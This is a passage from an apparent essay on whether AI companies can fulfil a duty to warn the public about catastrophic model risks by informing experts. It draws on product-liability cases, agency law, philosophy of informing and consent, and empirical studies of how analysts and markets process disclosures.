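Merrill (1968), in *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc.*, held that warning the medical society was not enough. No doctor had weighed the risks for Davis individually, so the usual reason for trusting an intermediary was missing. Wyeth had to warn the people taking the vaccine or require its buyer to do so. The company could easily have used posters, advertisements or a form to read and sign.

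Wyeth argued that a risk of less than one in a million was too small to need a warning. Merrill replied that the choice was not obvious, because an adult's chance of catching polio naturally that year was about as low. He also rejected a purely statistical approach when the possible harm was death or major disability. The medical society might have been right that vaccination was in the public interest, but neither it nor Wyeth could make the choice for everyone who came to the clinic.

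In *Reyes*, the intermediary was a nurse at a Texas county clinic who had read Wyeth's warning in the package insert. The nurse gave the vaccine to eight-month-old Anita Reyes in May 1970, but the clinic's nurses did not pass such warnings on to parents. Anita developed polio, and a jury awarded her family $200,000. Wyeth said it had no part in running the clinic and had not known how the vaccine would be given. Judge Wisdom held that it should have known, because it was common knowledge in the industry that most recipients got the vaccine at mass programmes or county clinics, where there was often no time for individual medical judgment.

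A 1985 article in the magazine *Regulation* criticized these rulings, calling *Reyes* the first notably troublesome vaccine decision and accusing judges of threatening public health to compensate a few suffering plaintiffs. A warning can do harm if it frightens people away from something that would protect them. That is a reason to explain a small risk carefully, but Wyeth's fact sheet had described the vaccine as completely safe for all ages.

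Advertising led to another exception. Norplant was a contraceptive that doctors implanted under a woman's skin. Wyeth advertised it heavily to women, and the advertisements contained no warnings of side effects, according to Quimbee's case summary, *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc*. New Jersey's Supreme Court held in 1999 that a company advertising a drug directly to patients could not rely only on warnings to their doctors. Law Journal Newsletters' *Perez v. Wyeth and Direct-to-Consumer Ads* (2005) described this as a novel exception to a rule that many states had written into statute, and few courts elsewhere have followed it. The reasoning is still sensible, because a company that can reach patients with advertisements can also reach them with warnings.

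West Virginia's highest court went further in *State ex rel. Johnson & Johnson Corp. v. Karl* (2007) by refusing to adopt the learned intermediary doctrine at all, largely because drug companies had begun to advertise directly to patients. The state legislature restored the defence by statute in 2016.

### A system card under the Webb test

Suppose an AI company publishes a system card like the one for GPT-6 Astra and names no one to pass it on. If the company claimed that it had informed the public by informing experts, it would have to prove several things under the Webb test.

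Astra's card would do fairly well on adequate warning, because it gives both biology scores, explains the threshold and states that OpenAI treats the capability as "High". OpenAI could not rely on experts' general knowledge of AI instead, because they cannot know from that how a new model did on private tests. Similarly, Johns-Manville's general knowledge of asbestos was no substitute for a warning about crocidolite. So the card has to contain the warning, and experts have to be able to find it. The card's safety overview does not mention biology, so an expert who read no further could miss the crucial facts, like Boeing's safety manager, who had them in a file he had not absorbed.

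Actual reliance is harder to prove. Special Electric could at least point to a buyer, whereas a company that posts a card on its website may expect somebody to write about it without relying on any particular person to tell the public. The California court would let a jury infer reliance from the parties' dealings, and AI companies do deal with outside evaluators. But METR's assignment on Claude Opus 5.5 concerned the pace of Anthropic's research, and nobody was assigned to explain the risk of pathogens to the public.

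The closest equivalent to Johns-Manville is a business that pays for access to a model and builds a product on it. The AI company has a contract with that business and could require it to warn its own users about, say, bad medical advice. Such warnings would do little to protect people from pathogens, since the people at risk may not be anybody's customers.

The gravity of the risk also counts against the company. A pathogen made with a model's help could kill a great many people. Nobody knows how likely that is, and the likelihood may be very low, but Wyeth had to ensure that Davis was warned of a risk of less than one in a million. The California court would expect a supplier to consider extra steps for a danger this serious, such as asking its intermediaries what they tell people and how. An AI company could ask this of the evaluators and journalists it already deals with.

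Whether intermediaries are likely to pass on the warning depends on which ones the company relies on. Specialists understand the card, but they mostly write for other specialists. Journalists can reach the public, but the headline of Franzen's article on Claude Opus 5.5 was about performance and price. A newspaper has less reason than a pipe manufacturer to hide a danger, but it has many other reasons to omit one. It also has no legal duty to warn its readers about AI risks, whereas brokers owe duties to their clients and doctors to their patients. Companies can read the coverage of their products, and if a company sees that it regularly omits a serious risk, the company is in much the same position as Wyeth, which knew that the clinics were not warning people.

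The company's defence is weakest on whether it could warn the public directly. A supplier that ships raw material by the truckload doesn't know who will use the finished product, but an AI company can reach its users directly through its website, launch page and app. It could publish a plain paragraph about biological risk on the same day as the card, with about as much effort as printing a warning on a bag of silica. The paragraph wouldn't need to include any detail that would help an attacker.

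The company could fairly reply that a direct warning might not work. The app reaches only users, and people who see too many warnings stop reading them. The California court has recognised that warnings about obvious dangers can make people disregard warnings in general. But a model's ability to help with a biological weapon is not obvious, and the company can reach at least some non-users through the same publicity it uses to sell the model. At most, this reply shows that the company needs intermediaries as well as direct warnings.

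On these facts I expect the defence to fail, mainly because no one has taken on informing the public and the company could do much of it itself. The company could also follow the *Davis* ruling by obliging someone else to pass on the warning. For instance, it could contract with an independent body to explain each card in plain language, and then check whether the explanation reached anyone.

### Injured users and the public at large

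AI companies can object that all these cases are about compensation, where a court decides who should pay for one past injury. The duty to inform the public exists before anyone is hurt, and it concerns millions of people, many of whom have never used the product.

The duty to warn can also extend beyond a product's users. FindLaw's *Legally Adequate Warning Labels* explains that section 388 covers people whom the supplier should expect the product's probable use to endanger. In 2021, Utah's Supreme Court held that boat manufacturers owe a duty to warn passengers as well as the driver, according to the American Law Institute's *The Institute in the Courts* (2022). Whether the manufacturers could meet that duty through the buyer depended on the same three factors as in *Webb*. But a passenger is much closer to a boat than a member of the public is to a stranger's conversation with an AI model.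 Making a pathogen is also a crime, and a court might well decide that it is not a "probable use" of the model.

A more serious difference is that knowing Astra's biology results would not let anyone protect herself, whereas Webb could have worn a respirator and Davis could have declined the vaccine. In a lawsuit, a victim would have to show that the missing warning caused her injury, and she would probably fail. For this kind of risk, it makes little sense to demand that a warning reach each person in time for her to take precautions. The demand makes more sense for cyberattacks, since people can update their software and back up their files.

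The objection also implies that a good intermediary could reduce the danger itself as well as pass on warnings. The rental shop in the ski-binding case could treat the boots as well as warn the skiers, and the court counted this in the manufacturer's favour. A regulator does something similar when it makes a company strengthen its safeguards. An AI company should therefore get some credit for informing a capable regulator, even if the regulator never explains the biology scores to anyone.

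But this credit does not cover everything. Merrill would not let a medical society decide for Davis that a risk was worth taking. For a risk that everybody shares, the nearest thing to Davis's choice is a vote. A regulator that acts on confidential reports may make people safer while leaving them unable to judge whether it has done enough. (Whether a company can ever meet a moral duty to them through somebody else is a further question.)

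Most of the Webb test can still apply despite these changes, because it concerns how the supplier behaved before the injury. The California court described product liability as a way to encourage conduct that companies can carry out, not only to spread losses. An AI company can give experts the full facts, find out whether the experts are willing and able to act on those facts or explain them, and tell the public directly where this is easy.

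As in product-warning law, the company should also bear the burden of proof, because it knows whom it was relying on to inform the public and why, while outsiders can only guess. SB 53 does not require a large developer to show that any particular reader understood its documents or told anyone else about them.

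## The view that the duty is owed to the people at risk themselves

Securities law and product-warning law both allow a company to inform people through someone else, though under different conditions. On a third view, an AI company cannot do this, because it owes what it knows to each person its model puts at risk.

### Duties owed to somebody

A directed duty is one that a person owes to someone in particular, so breaking it wrongs that person. De Kenessey (2024) gives the example of stamping on somebody's sand castle for fun, which is bad and also wrongs the castle's owner. By contrast, a collector who burns a Rembrandt he owns may act badly without wronging anyone in particular.

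The difference matters most after someone breaks a duty. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the philosopher Julian Jonker imagined Jay-Z breaking a promise to Beyoncé. He would have to apologise and make it up to her. Members of the public may disapprove, but only she can forgive him.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a duty owed to one person rather than another. May (2015) discusses three theories in *Directed Duties*. On the control theory, a duty is owed to whoever can waive it. On the demand theory, it is owed to whoever has the standing to demand that it be fulfilled, and on the interest theory, it is owed to the person whose interests are the reason for it.

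All three theories suggest that an AI company's duty to inform is owed to the people at risk. METR could not release OpenAI from its duty to tell the public about the risk from pathogens, although any one person could decline to hear about it. A person at risk can demand this information without explaining why it is her business. The reason for the duty is her interest in her own safety and choices, which is different from a reporter's interest in reporting a story.

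An AI company has a duty to inform people because it exposes them to a risk, and it owes that duty to each person it exposes. A defender of informing the public through experts could reply that a duty to millions of strangers is owed to nobody, like a duty to be a good corporate citizen, so a company might perform it best by telling whoever can do the most good. But a driver owes care to every pedestrian on the road, including those he will never meet, and the number of pedestrians doesn't weaken the duty to any of them.

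Even if the company owes the duty to the people at risk, it doesn't follow that it must inform each of them itself. A borrower can repay a lender by sending the money with a friend, as long as it arrives, but apologising to the lender's neighbour is not apologising to the lender. We need an account of what informing is to know whether it is more like repayment or apology.

### Informing as an act with an audience

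In *Information and communication*, a chapter of *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), the philosophers Manson and O'Neill argue that common metaphors give people the wrong idea of informing. We talk as if information were a substance that documents contain and that flows from one person to another. In the next chapter, *Informing and communicating*, they call this the conduit/container model and contrast it with an "agency model", on which informing is something one person does in relation to another. Like other actions, informing can fail. A surgeon who states all the facts about an operation in English to a patient who speaks only Polish has not informed the patient of any of them.

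Manson and O'Neill wrote about medicine, where doctor and patient usually talk face to face. Their distinction matters even more when the two parties communicate through someone else. On the conduit model, an expert passes information from the company to the public, and the company has informed the public if the information reaches them.

On the agency model, informing an expert and informing the public are separate acts. OpenAI informs a biosecurity researcher, who may later inform newspaper readers. She decides what to tell them and is responsible if she gets it wrong. If she never writes anything, nobody has informed the readers.

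People can still speak through others. When a court interpreter translates a judge's question, the question comes from the judge. Similarly, if an AI company hired writers to explain its system card in plain language, the company would be informing the public, provided that readers could follow the explanation. An independent reporter, however, doesn't speak for the company.

O'Neill has made a related criticism of transparency rules. *Black box medicine and transparency* (Ordish, Brigden and Hall, 2020) explains her view that transparency requires an organisation only to disclose certain kinds of content, which it can do without making the content relevant or accessible to anyone. In her own essay, *Transparency and the Ethics of Communication*, O'Neill calls transparency "an effective antidote to secrecy" but argues that it demands too little for effective communication. California's rule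 that AI companies post their documents online fits this description well.

Longer documents would not solve the problem. In a passage from 2003 quoted in *Medicine is Patriarchal, But Alternative Medicine is Not the Answer*, O'Neill proposed that patients receive "extendable information", a first layer with easy access to more specific layers. She also wanted patients to be able to judge for themselves that nobody was deceiving or coercing them. A launch page with a link to a system card has this layered structure, but it works only if the first layer mentions the danger, because otherwise readers have no reason to look further.

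Technical details may matter even to people who can't follow them. In *Exploring patient perspectives on the secondary use of their personal health information*, an interview study, patients regarded it as disrespectful not to be told how their health information was used, including the technical details. One participant would have read the security details even though they expected them to be "double Dutch". Health records are more personal than a model's test scores, so the comparison is loose. But it gives companies a reason to publish the full card to everyone, along with a plain account of it, rather than send the card only to specialists.

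### Protection, consent and accountability

Whether an expert can receive information in someone's place also depends on what that person would have done with it. That person might have used it to protect herself, to consent to a risk or refuse it, or to hold the company to account.

When the purpose of informing people is to protect them, informing experts instead often works well. Suppose an AI company finds that its model can break into a popular web browser, and it privately tells the browser's maker. The maker writes a fix, which installs itself on the laptops of people who have never heard of the model. Telling those people directly would have helped them less, since they could not have repaired the browser and the news might have reached criminals before the fix was ready. A fair share price protects uninformed investors in much the same way.

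But sometimes only the person at risk can take the precaution. If a model can imitate the voice of the teacher's grandson on the telephone, she has to know to hang up and ring him back, because an expert who knows about the trick can't do this for her.

Consent is much harder to delegate. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* defines valid consent as an act by which a person waives her own right against something. Suppose a hospital wants an AI model to record and summarise its appointments, and its data protection officer has read the developer's documents and is satisfied with them. His approval might give a patient good reason to agree, but it doesn't count as her consent, because the right to a private conversation with her doctor is hers to waive.

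According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the doctrine of informed consent replaced an ethos of trusting doctors' decisions, often because people assumed that "doctor knows best". A parent can still consent for a small child, and an adult can appoint somebody to decide for her if she loses the ability. Neither the parent nor the appointee needs to know much medicine, because their authority comes from the law or from the patient.

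However, individual consent can't be the general standard for catastrophic risks. Manson and O'Neill, in *Trust, accountability and transparency*, argue that informed consent doesn't apply to public goods. A city, for example, can't purify the water supply only for the households that agree. The risk of an engineered pandemic is shared in the same way, and if everyone exposed to it had a veto, one objector could stop the release of any capable model. The consent purpose therefore supports telling users and patients directly about risks they can decline individually, but for shared risks it supports at most a say in a collective decision.

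When a company informs only experts, the people with grounds to complain may lack the information they need to do so. Suppose a company discovers that its safeguards against hacking requests often fail. It tells an outside evaluator, who has signed a confidentiality agreement, and then releases the model anyway. Criminals use the model to shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital cancels a man's operation. The evaluator knows what the company knew but can't tell the patient. The patient blames the criminals and perhaps the hospital, and he never learns that he has a complaint against the company.

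Experts who were free to speak would be very useful to him. He could hardly have tested the safeguards himself, and a prosecutor could punish the company more effectively than he could. But on Jonker's account, the company owes the apology and the redress to him, and he can't ask for either if he doesn't know that it wronged him. His ignorance can also benefit the wrongdoer. O'Neill and Bardrick (2017), in *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency*, observe that in many failures of trustworthiness, one side has exploited knowing more than the other.

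### Whom the public has appointed

The law often treats one person's knowledge as another's. Suppose a tenant writes to the landlord's letting agent that the boiler is leaking gas. The agent forgets to pass this on, and the boiler explodes. The landlord can't defend himself by saying that nobody told him, because notice to his agent counts as notice to him. In agency law, the landlord is called the principal, the person for whom the agent acts.

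Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American law, notice given to an agent counts as notice to the principal only if the agent has authority to receive it or the principal has led others to believe that she does. Facts that an agent learns in other ways generally count as the principal's knowledge only if they are material to the agent's duties. Even then, they generally do not count if the agent is acting against the principal's interests.

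The rule is fair to the landlord because he chose the agent and can instruct her, dismiss her or sue her for her mistake. Her expertise is irrelevant, and if the tenant had written to the best gas engineer in the city instead, the landlord would not have had notice. Similarly, an AI company that informs the best biosecurity researcher in the country has not given notice to the people at risk, unless they have appointed that researcher to hear from it.

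The law sometimes treats people as informed even when they have appointed nobody to receive information for them. Publication in the Federal Register, the American government's daily journal, generally counts as notice to everyone affected by a new rule, though few of them read it. Otherwise people could escape a rule by never looking it up. But Congress gave the Register this status by statute, and a company can't give its system card the same status by putting it online.

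The public did not appoint most of the people who read system cards. METR examined Claude Opus 5.5 under an agreement with Anthropic, and academics and watchdogs choose their own work. Newspaper readers do choose their newspaper and can cancel their subscriptions, which is a weak form of appointment. But they are paying for news, and nobody would say they had been warned if an editor received a warning and decided not to print it.

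Public officials are better candidates. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) interviewed government staff and vendors about the GovAI Coalition FactSheet, a form that describes AI products to public bodies that may buy them. The staff who read it work for the public, but their job is to decide what their own agency should buy and how to manage it. Under the agency rule, a city purchasing officer who happened to learn that a model could help with a pathogen probably would not learn it on behalf of the city's residents.

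A regulator under an elected government has the best claim to receive information on behalf of the people at risk. In California, elected legislators passed SB 53, which names the Office of Emergency Services as the recipient of companies' confidential summaries. That gives the office clear authority to receive the summaries, and voters who dislike how the state handles them can elect somebody else.

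The comparison with a letting agent is imperfect. A voter can't instruct or dismiss an official, and elections are mostly about other things. The office also answers only to California, while a pathogen could kill people in Leeds or Lagos who have no vote there. Most importantly, the law keeps the summaries confidential, so a Californian can't find out from the office what is in them, whereas a landlord can ask his agent what the tenant said.

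Some of this secrecy may be justified, but it changes what the regulator can do for the public. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* distinguishes a literacy gap, which calls for expert interpretation, from deliberate secrecy, which calls for someone to question why information is being withheld. A regulator can fill a literacy gap only if it is allowed to explain to the public what it has read.

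An elected government's regulator can receive information on behalf of that country's citizens when the purpose is to protect them, provided it has the power to act on what it learns. It can also help hold companies accountable by investigating and punishing them. But citizens can't judge the regulator itself if they don't know what companies have told it.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, reach a compatible conclusion for different reasons. They argue that organisations that use algorithms to decide, for instance, who gets a job or a loan are, to varying degrees, agents of the public. They use "agent" in the economists' looser sense, for somebody who is supposed to serve another person's interests but may serve her own. These organisations often say they need secrecy to protect trade secrets or stop people gaming the system, but Cofone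 and Strandburg warn that such claims can hide bias or poor work.

They regard disclosure to the public as the "gold standard". When a disclosure is harmless but useless to most people, such as computer code with the sensitive parts removed, they recommend expert audiences "in addition to" the public. The expert audiences they discuss include independent auditors, government agencies with relevant expertise, and courts that can examine evidence in confidence. Where publication would do real harm, they accept that only the experts should see the information.

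Cofone and Strandburg also warn that each of these experts can become an unreliable agent. An auditor may go easy on the organisation that pays it, so they advise paying attention to how auditors are funded. They suggest that unions or public-interest groups could represent the people affected, perhaps with a fiduciary duty of loyalty, which would legally require them to put those people's interests first. They admit there are "no perfect solutions". Even a loyal expert may lack some of the necessary knowledge, because assessing these systems requires understanding both data science and the field in which they are used. Assessing Astra's biology results likewise takes someone who understands both AI testing and pathogens.

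Cofone and Strandburg's argument needs some adjustment for catastrophic risk. Secrecy is easier to defend when the person who might misuse a disclosure is a terrorist rather than a job applicant adjusting her CV. But a company can still start with what is safe to tell everyone and justify each exception. Cofone and Strandburg see no legitimate reason to hide a system's error rates. The closest equivalent for Astra is its "High" rating in biology, which is already public in the card.

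### The reply from dependence on experts

Defenders of the expert route can reply that this asks too much of ordinary people, who depend on experts for most of what they know. The philosopher John Hardwig made the classic case for this kind of dependence in "Epistemic Dependence" (1985). He argued that it was rational for him to believe that smoking causes lung cancer, though he had not collected the evidence and might not have understood all of it. In his view, if a lay person has good reason to think an expert has good reason to believe something, the lay person has good reason to believe it too. Trying to work it out alone would often be less rational, because she would probably do it worse.

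Hardwig thought experts, too, have to rely on what others know. He described a physics paper with 99 authors, who relied on one another because none of them could have done the whole experiment alone. If physicists can't check all the evidence for their own paper themselves, an AI company can hardly owe every member of the public a full understanding of its biology tests.

Showing people more of the evidence may mislead them. John's *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* uses climate science to argue that scientists have no basic obligation to be transparent. According to Moore (2018), one of John's reasons is that people who see how science is really done may reject sound findings because the process doesn't match their idea of good science. John thinks this happened in "Climategate", when somebody published climate researchers' private emails. Nguyen's *Transparency is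 Surveillance* develops O'Neill's argument that transparency can lead experts to conceal their actual reasons and invent others for the public.

These are good reasons to keep a system card technical enough for specialists to use, but weaker reasons to leave the public out. John is willing to let scientists "well-lead" people, which means guiding them towards true beliefs without showing them everything. It is risky to let a company do this when it makes more money if its customers are calm. People can also understand that a company's model might help somebody make a biological weapon, even if the company's laboratory methods confuse them.

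Relying on experts is also difficult when they disagree. In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could choose between them. She can listen to their arguments and notice whether one side answers the other's objections. She can find out how many other experts agree, though this means little if they are all repeating one person's opinion. She can also look at their credentials, interests, biases and track records. She can check a track record even if she doesn't understand the expert's methods, for example by seeing whether an eclipse happens when an astronomer predicted it would.

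Goldman's answer gives lay people a realistic way to use experts, but only if they have enough information. To apply it to Astra, they would need to know who examined the biology results, who paid those experts and whether any of them disagreed. An expert's track record is harder to establish, because most of the catastrophes in question have never happened. Lay people might have to judge the experts by their smaller predictions, such as how soon a model would pass a particular test.

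In "Rational Deliberation among Experts and Citizens" (2012), the political philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that citizens should choose society's aims, while experts work out how to achieve them. For AI, experts might estimate how much a model raises the risk of a pandemic and which safeguards would lower it, and citizens would decide how much of that risk to accept for benefits such as faster medical research. Citizens wouldn't need to understand the experts' theories, but they would need some assurance that the experts were pursuing the citizens' aims. Christiano thinks this could come partly from competition between experts, and partly from people such as politicians who understand enough of a specialist's work to question it.

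This reply defeats the most demanding version of the direct view, which would require a company to make everyone understand its evidence. People can be informed about biological risk without being able to follow a refusal-adjusted score. But Hardwig's lay person has heard the experts' conclusion and has some reason to trust them. Someone who has never heard that AI might help people make pathogens has no belief about it, so she isn't deferring to experts. Many smokers in the 1950s were in this position. They could have relied on what researchers knew, but nobody had told them.

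Christiano's division of labour has the same gap, because citizens can't decide how much risk to accept if they don't know they face it. They need to hear in plain words what the model might help someone do, roughly how sure the company is, and who has checked.

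## Whether expert readers protect lay investors in practice

The securities argument assumes that professionals read what companies file, notice what matters and trade until the price reflects it. Researchers have tested these assumptions on American shares for decades, using download records to see what readers looked at and prices to see how they reacted. System cards have no price, so the stock market offers the best available test of whether informing experts protects everyone else.

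### How many people read an annual report

A company with publicly traded shares must file an annual report with the SEC, which posts it in a free online database called EDGAR. In *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors*, Loughran and McDonald (2017) counted requests for these reports in EDGAR's server logs from 2003 to 2012. The average company's report received only 28.4 requests immediately after filing. Reports from companies without publicly traded shares attracted almost as much interest, which is odd if the readers were trying to value shares. Loughran and McDonald concluded that investors generally do not research what shares are worth.

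People requested other filings less often. Westfall's *How much is too much, how little is too little?* reports from the same study that EDGAR held more than four million Form 4s, on which executives disclose dealings in their own company's shares. People requested these forms 137,013 times in ten years, or about once for every thirty forms.

These counts leave out some serious readers. Many professionals get filings through paid services such as Bloomberg. Loughran and McDonald also exclude automated downloads, and they count any internet address with 50 or more downloads in a day as a robot (University of Notre Dame, *EDGAR Server Log*). That rule could exclude a busy analyst, as well as investment funds that use computers to read every filing. According to Westfall, robot requests rose sharply after 2008 while human requests stayed flat.

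The expert argument can also hold when a filing has few readers. Twenty-eight would be enough if a few of them managed large funds and read carefully. There is some evidence that experts use the filings. *Factors associated with price reactions and analysts’ forecast revisions around SEC filings* reports that analysts revised their profit forecasts around filing dates even before the EDGAR database existed. It credits EDGAR with opening the reports to individual investors. *Sophisticated Investor Attention and Market Reaction to Earnings Announcements* (2019) found that when people had downloaded more of a company's filings beforehand, its profit announcements surprised the market less. This is only a correlation, but it is what the theory predicts.

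### Warnings that the market missed

Experts can read a document and still miss the important part. In *Blinded by the Light*, Paredes (2003), a law professor, argued that securities law paid too little attention to whether people could use what companies disclosed. People with too much information tend to use shortcuts and may make worse decisions than they would with less. He asked whether this was also true of the expert "filters" on whom the system relies, and he called for more evidence before anyone cut back disclosure rules.

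The best-known evidence comes from *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018), which uses the annual and quarterly reports of American public companies from 1995 to 2014. The average annual report in the sample had 44,430 words, slightly more than OpenAI's card for Astra. Annual reports became about six times as long over those twenty years.

Companies usually copy most of each report from the previous year's, so Cohen and colleagues measured how much the text had changed. One of their four measures divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number that appear in either. "We expect demand to increase" and "We expect worldwide demand to increase" share five of six words, for a score of 0.83. "We expect weakness in sales" shares two of eight words with the first sentence, for a score of 0.25.

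Cohen and colleagues then calculated what an investor would have earned by buying the fifth of companies whose reports had changed least and betting against the fifth whose reports had changed most. Adjusted for common risk factors, the strategy's returns were between 0.34% and 0.58% a month, or up to 7% a year. Changes to the reports' section on risk factors seemed especially informative, with returns of up to 1.88% a month, though the researchers call the results for individual sections only suggestive.

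Prices hardly moved when the reports came out. They fell over the following months, as the bad news emerged through news coverage or poor profits, and did not recover. Analysts missed the signs too, since profits tended to fall short of their forecasts after the wording changed.

Baxter, a large medical products company, is an example. In its annual report for 2008, it said more charges were possible over its Colleague pump, which delivers drugs and fluids into a patient's veins. In the next report, published on 23 February 2010, it warned of "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments" and mentioned recalls 50% more often. The share price did not react for two months. In late April the *New York Times* reported that regulators were tightening the rules on such pumps, and in early May that Baxter was recalling the Colleague. The shares fell more than 20% in about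 two weeks.

Anyone who bought Baxter shares in March 2010 paid a price that did not reflect a warning the company had already published. Lay investors who relied on experts to analyze the company's reports were not protected, because the experts had not done that work. Baxter was in the S&P 500, whereas Cox had expected this problem mainly at small companies that analysts neglect. Across the sample, the companies whose reports changed most were larger on average than those whose reports changed least.

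The study's measures are based on word counts, not meaning, and many changes in wording are insignificant. Cohen and colleagues infer inattention from later returns, so some of the effect could be a reward for a risk they did not measure. The data end in 2014. But the lack of any reaction on the filing date is hard to reconcile with the claim in *Wielgos* that professional traders absorb the information in these documents.

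### A front page about old news

EntreMed, a small biotechnology company, is an example of the opposite error. In November 1997 the journal *Nature* published a study of one of its experimental cancer drugs, and popular newspapers reported it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *EntreMed Stock Rides Wave of Optimism About 2 Drugs*, the shares rose 28% that day to $15.25. By Friday 1 May 1998 they were back at about $12. That Sunday the *New York Times* put the drugs on its front page, although it had already covered the *Nature* study in November. On Monday the shares reached $85 and closed at $51.81. EntreMed's finance chief said the article had made more people aware of the research and there were no new findings.

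Gur Huberman and Tomer Regev made the episode famous in "Contagious Speculation and a Cure for Cancer" (2001). They noted that the shares closed above $30 in the following three weeks and the enthusiasm spread to other biotechnology companies.

The price can't have been right both before and after the weekend, because nothing about the drugs had changed. If $12 was about right on Friday, specialists had priced the share correctly and lay investors then pushed the price too high. In theory, professionals should have sold until it came back down, but betting against a share means borrowing it and risking large losses if enthusiasm grows, so experts may not act even when they know a price is wrong. If $12 was too low, the experts had undervalued public information for five months.

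This single case was chosen because it was extreme, so it is weak evidence of how often such things happen. But it does show that a stock's price can fail to reflect what specialists know, even when the information is public. A lay reader who saw the front-page story on Sunday and bought at $85 on Monday had lost almost two-fifths of her money by the end of the day.

### What happens when an analyst leaves

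These failures might suggest that expert readers make little difference. This is hard to test by comparing companies with many analysts to companies with few, because analysts often drop a company when they expect it to do badly. A fall in its share price might then reflect its bad prospects rather than the loss of the analyst.

Kelly and Ljungqvist (2009) avoided this problem in *Testing Asymmetric-Information Asset Pricing Models*. Between 2000 and early 2008, 43 American brokerage firms closed their research departments for business reasons unrelated to their analysts' opinions of the companies they followed. The closures ended 4,429 cases of an analyst following a company. Kelly and Ljungqvist checked that the closures were unrelated to the companies' prospects by comparing later profits. Profits tended to disappoint after brokers chose to drop individual companies, but the closures did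 not predict later profits.

On the day of a closure, the affected shares fell by an average of 0.45% to 1.12%, depending on the benchmark, and had not recovered a month later. The gap between dealers' buying and selling prices widened slightly compared with the gap for similar companies' shares. Large institutions bought more of the affected shares while individual investors sold. A second test, based on the deaths of analysts in the attacks of 11 September 2001, gave similar results. The published version, Kelly and Ljungqvist (2012), used three natural experiments and reached the same conclusion.

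Losing one analyst lowered a company's value by about half a percent to one percent, a substantial effect given that the average company in the sample had more than ten. Kelly and Ljungqvist explain that institutions can replace a lost analyst fairly cheaply, but individuals usually can't. Individuals then know less about what they are buying, so they want a lower price or don't buy.

Other experts partly fill the gap. Chen, Kelly and Wu (2020) found in *Sophisticated Investors and Market Efficiency* that hedge funds gathered more information about the affected companies after the same closures and traded on it more aggressively, which partly restored the accuracy of prices. The funds also earned higher returns on those shares, so a few investors profited from the kind of analysis that many had previously received for free.

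Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk studied mergers of brokerage firms in "Competition and Bias" (2010). Merging firms often have two analysts following the same company and let one of them go. Hong and Kacperczyk found that the remaining analysts' profit forecasts then became more optimistic, relative to forecasts for similar companies that the mergers did not affect. The effect was much stronger where few analysts had followed the company before the merger. Analysts apparently keep one another honest, because an inflated forecast looks worse beside a realistic one. One or two expert readers may therefore be much less reliable than ten who are no better qualified.

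### Who pays the experts

Much of analysts' optimism comes from how their research is funded. Kelly and Ljungqvist write that a firm can't keep its research private for long, so clients are reluctant to pay for it. Brokers traditionally gave research away and covered the cost from trading and investment banking. But investment banks want companies to hire them to sell shares, and a company is less likely to hire a bank whose analyst has told investors to avoid the company.

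After the technology crash of 2000, New York's attorney general obtained emails in which Merrill Lynch's best-known internet analyst privately disparaged shares that his firm was recommending to the public. In April 2003 ten large Wall Street firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle similar charges. They had to separate research from investment banking and spend part of the money on independent research for their clients.

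Biased advice does the most harm to those who take it at face value. Ulrike Malmendier and Devin Shanthikumar, in "Are Small Investors Naive about Incentives?" (2007), found that large professional traders discounted analysts' recommendations, treating a "buy" as little more than a "hold", while small lay investors followed them literally.

The settlement also made it harder for firms to pay for research out of banking fees. Those fees created the conflict of interest that made the experts unreliable, but firms could not have afforded some of the experts without them. Kelly and Ljungqvist list the settlement's restriction among the reasons brokers gave up research, along with weak trading income and pressure on commissions.

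Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis were a much larger failure. Banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities too complicated for most buyers to analyse, and buyers relied on agencies such as Moody's to grade them. The bank selling the security paid for the grade and could take its business to another agency. In 2011 the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had set up, reported that Moody's gave its top grade to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the securities given that grade in 2006.

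The agencies made honest mistakes too, especially about how far house prices could fall. But most buyers of these securities were institutions, such as banks and pension funds, that had their own experts. Many relied on the agencies to read the disclosures for them, and ordinary people bore some of the losses through their pensions. Several experts can look like independent checks when they are all relying on one reader paid by the company that wrote the disclosure.

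### Who gains from disclosures that are hard to read

Even honest experts may gain more from disclosure than lay people do. In *Financial Disclosure and Market Transparency with Costly Information Processing*, Di Maggio and Pagano (2014) model a market where reading disclosures takes effort and some investors are better at it. The skilled readers, called speculators, trade only to profit from their skill. The others, called hedgers, want to buy for ordinary reasons such as reducing a risk they already face. A seller meets possible buyers one at a time.

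For example, suppose four bundles of mortgages look alike, but two are worth $120 and two are worth $80. If nobody can tell them apart, a buyer should pay up to $100 for one. The seller then publishes documents that only a hedge fund can follow. The fund gets the first look at two of the bundles, one good and one bad, and buys the good one. The remaining three are worth $280, or about $93 each. An unskilled buyer who realises that the fund may have rejected the bundle she is offered should pay no more than $93. The fund also knows that the seller will struggle to find another buyer, so it can offer less than it otherwise would.

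The disclosure has widened the gap between the two kinds of investor, who knew equally little before it. But Di Maggio and Pagano do not conclude that hedgers are better off without disclosure. Hedgers can study the documents too, though it takes them more effort, and avoid some bad purchases. The lower price mainly hurts the seller, so the seller may prefer to publish nothing. In an earlier version of the paper, Di Maggio and Pagano (2012) expected sellers to make this choice mostly with complex products such as bundled mortgages, where skilled readers have the most to gain.

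The hedgers in the model also understand their disadvantage. Real lay investors often don't, like the small traders who took analysts' recommendations at face value. A buyer who keeps paying $100 for bundles worth $93 loses an average of $7 each time because of the fund's skill. When reading is very hard for ordinary investors, the model implies that a regulator may do better to keep them out of the market and let the seller deal only with the "smart money".

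Professionals have also paid to read filings sooner. IR Impact's *Fast traders receive SEC filings ‘10 seconds early’* (2014) describes research on more than 18,000 filings, which found that subscribers to a direct feed received them an average of about ten seconds before they appeared on the public website. This makes no difference to somebody investing for retirement, but anyone who traded with a subscriber in those seconds was at a disadvantage.

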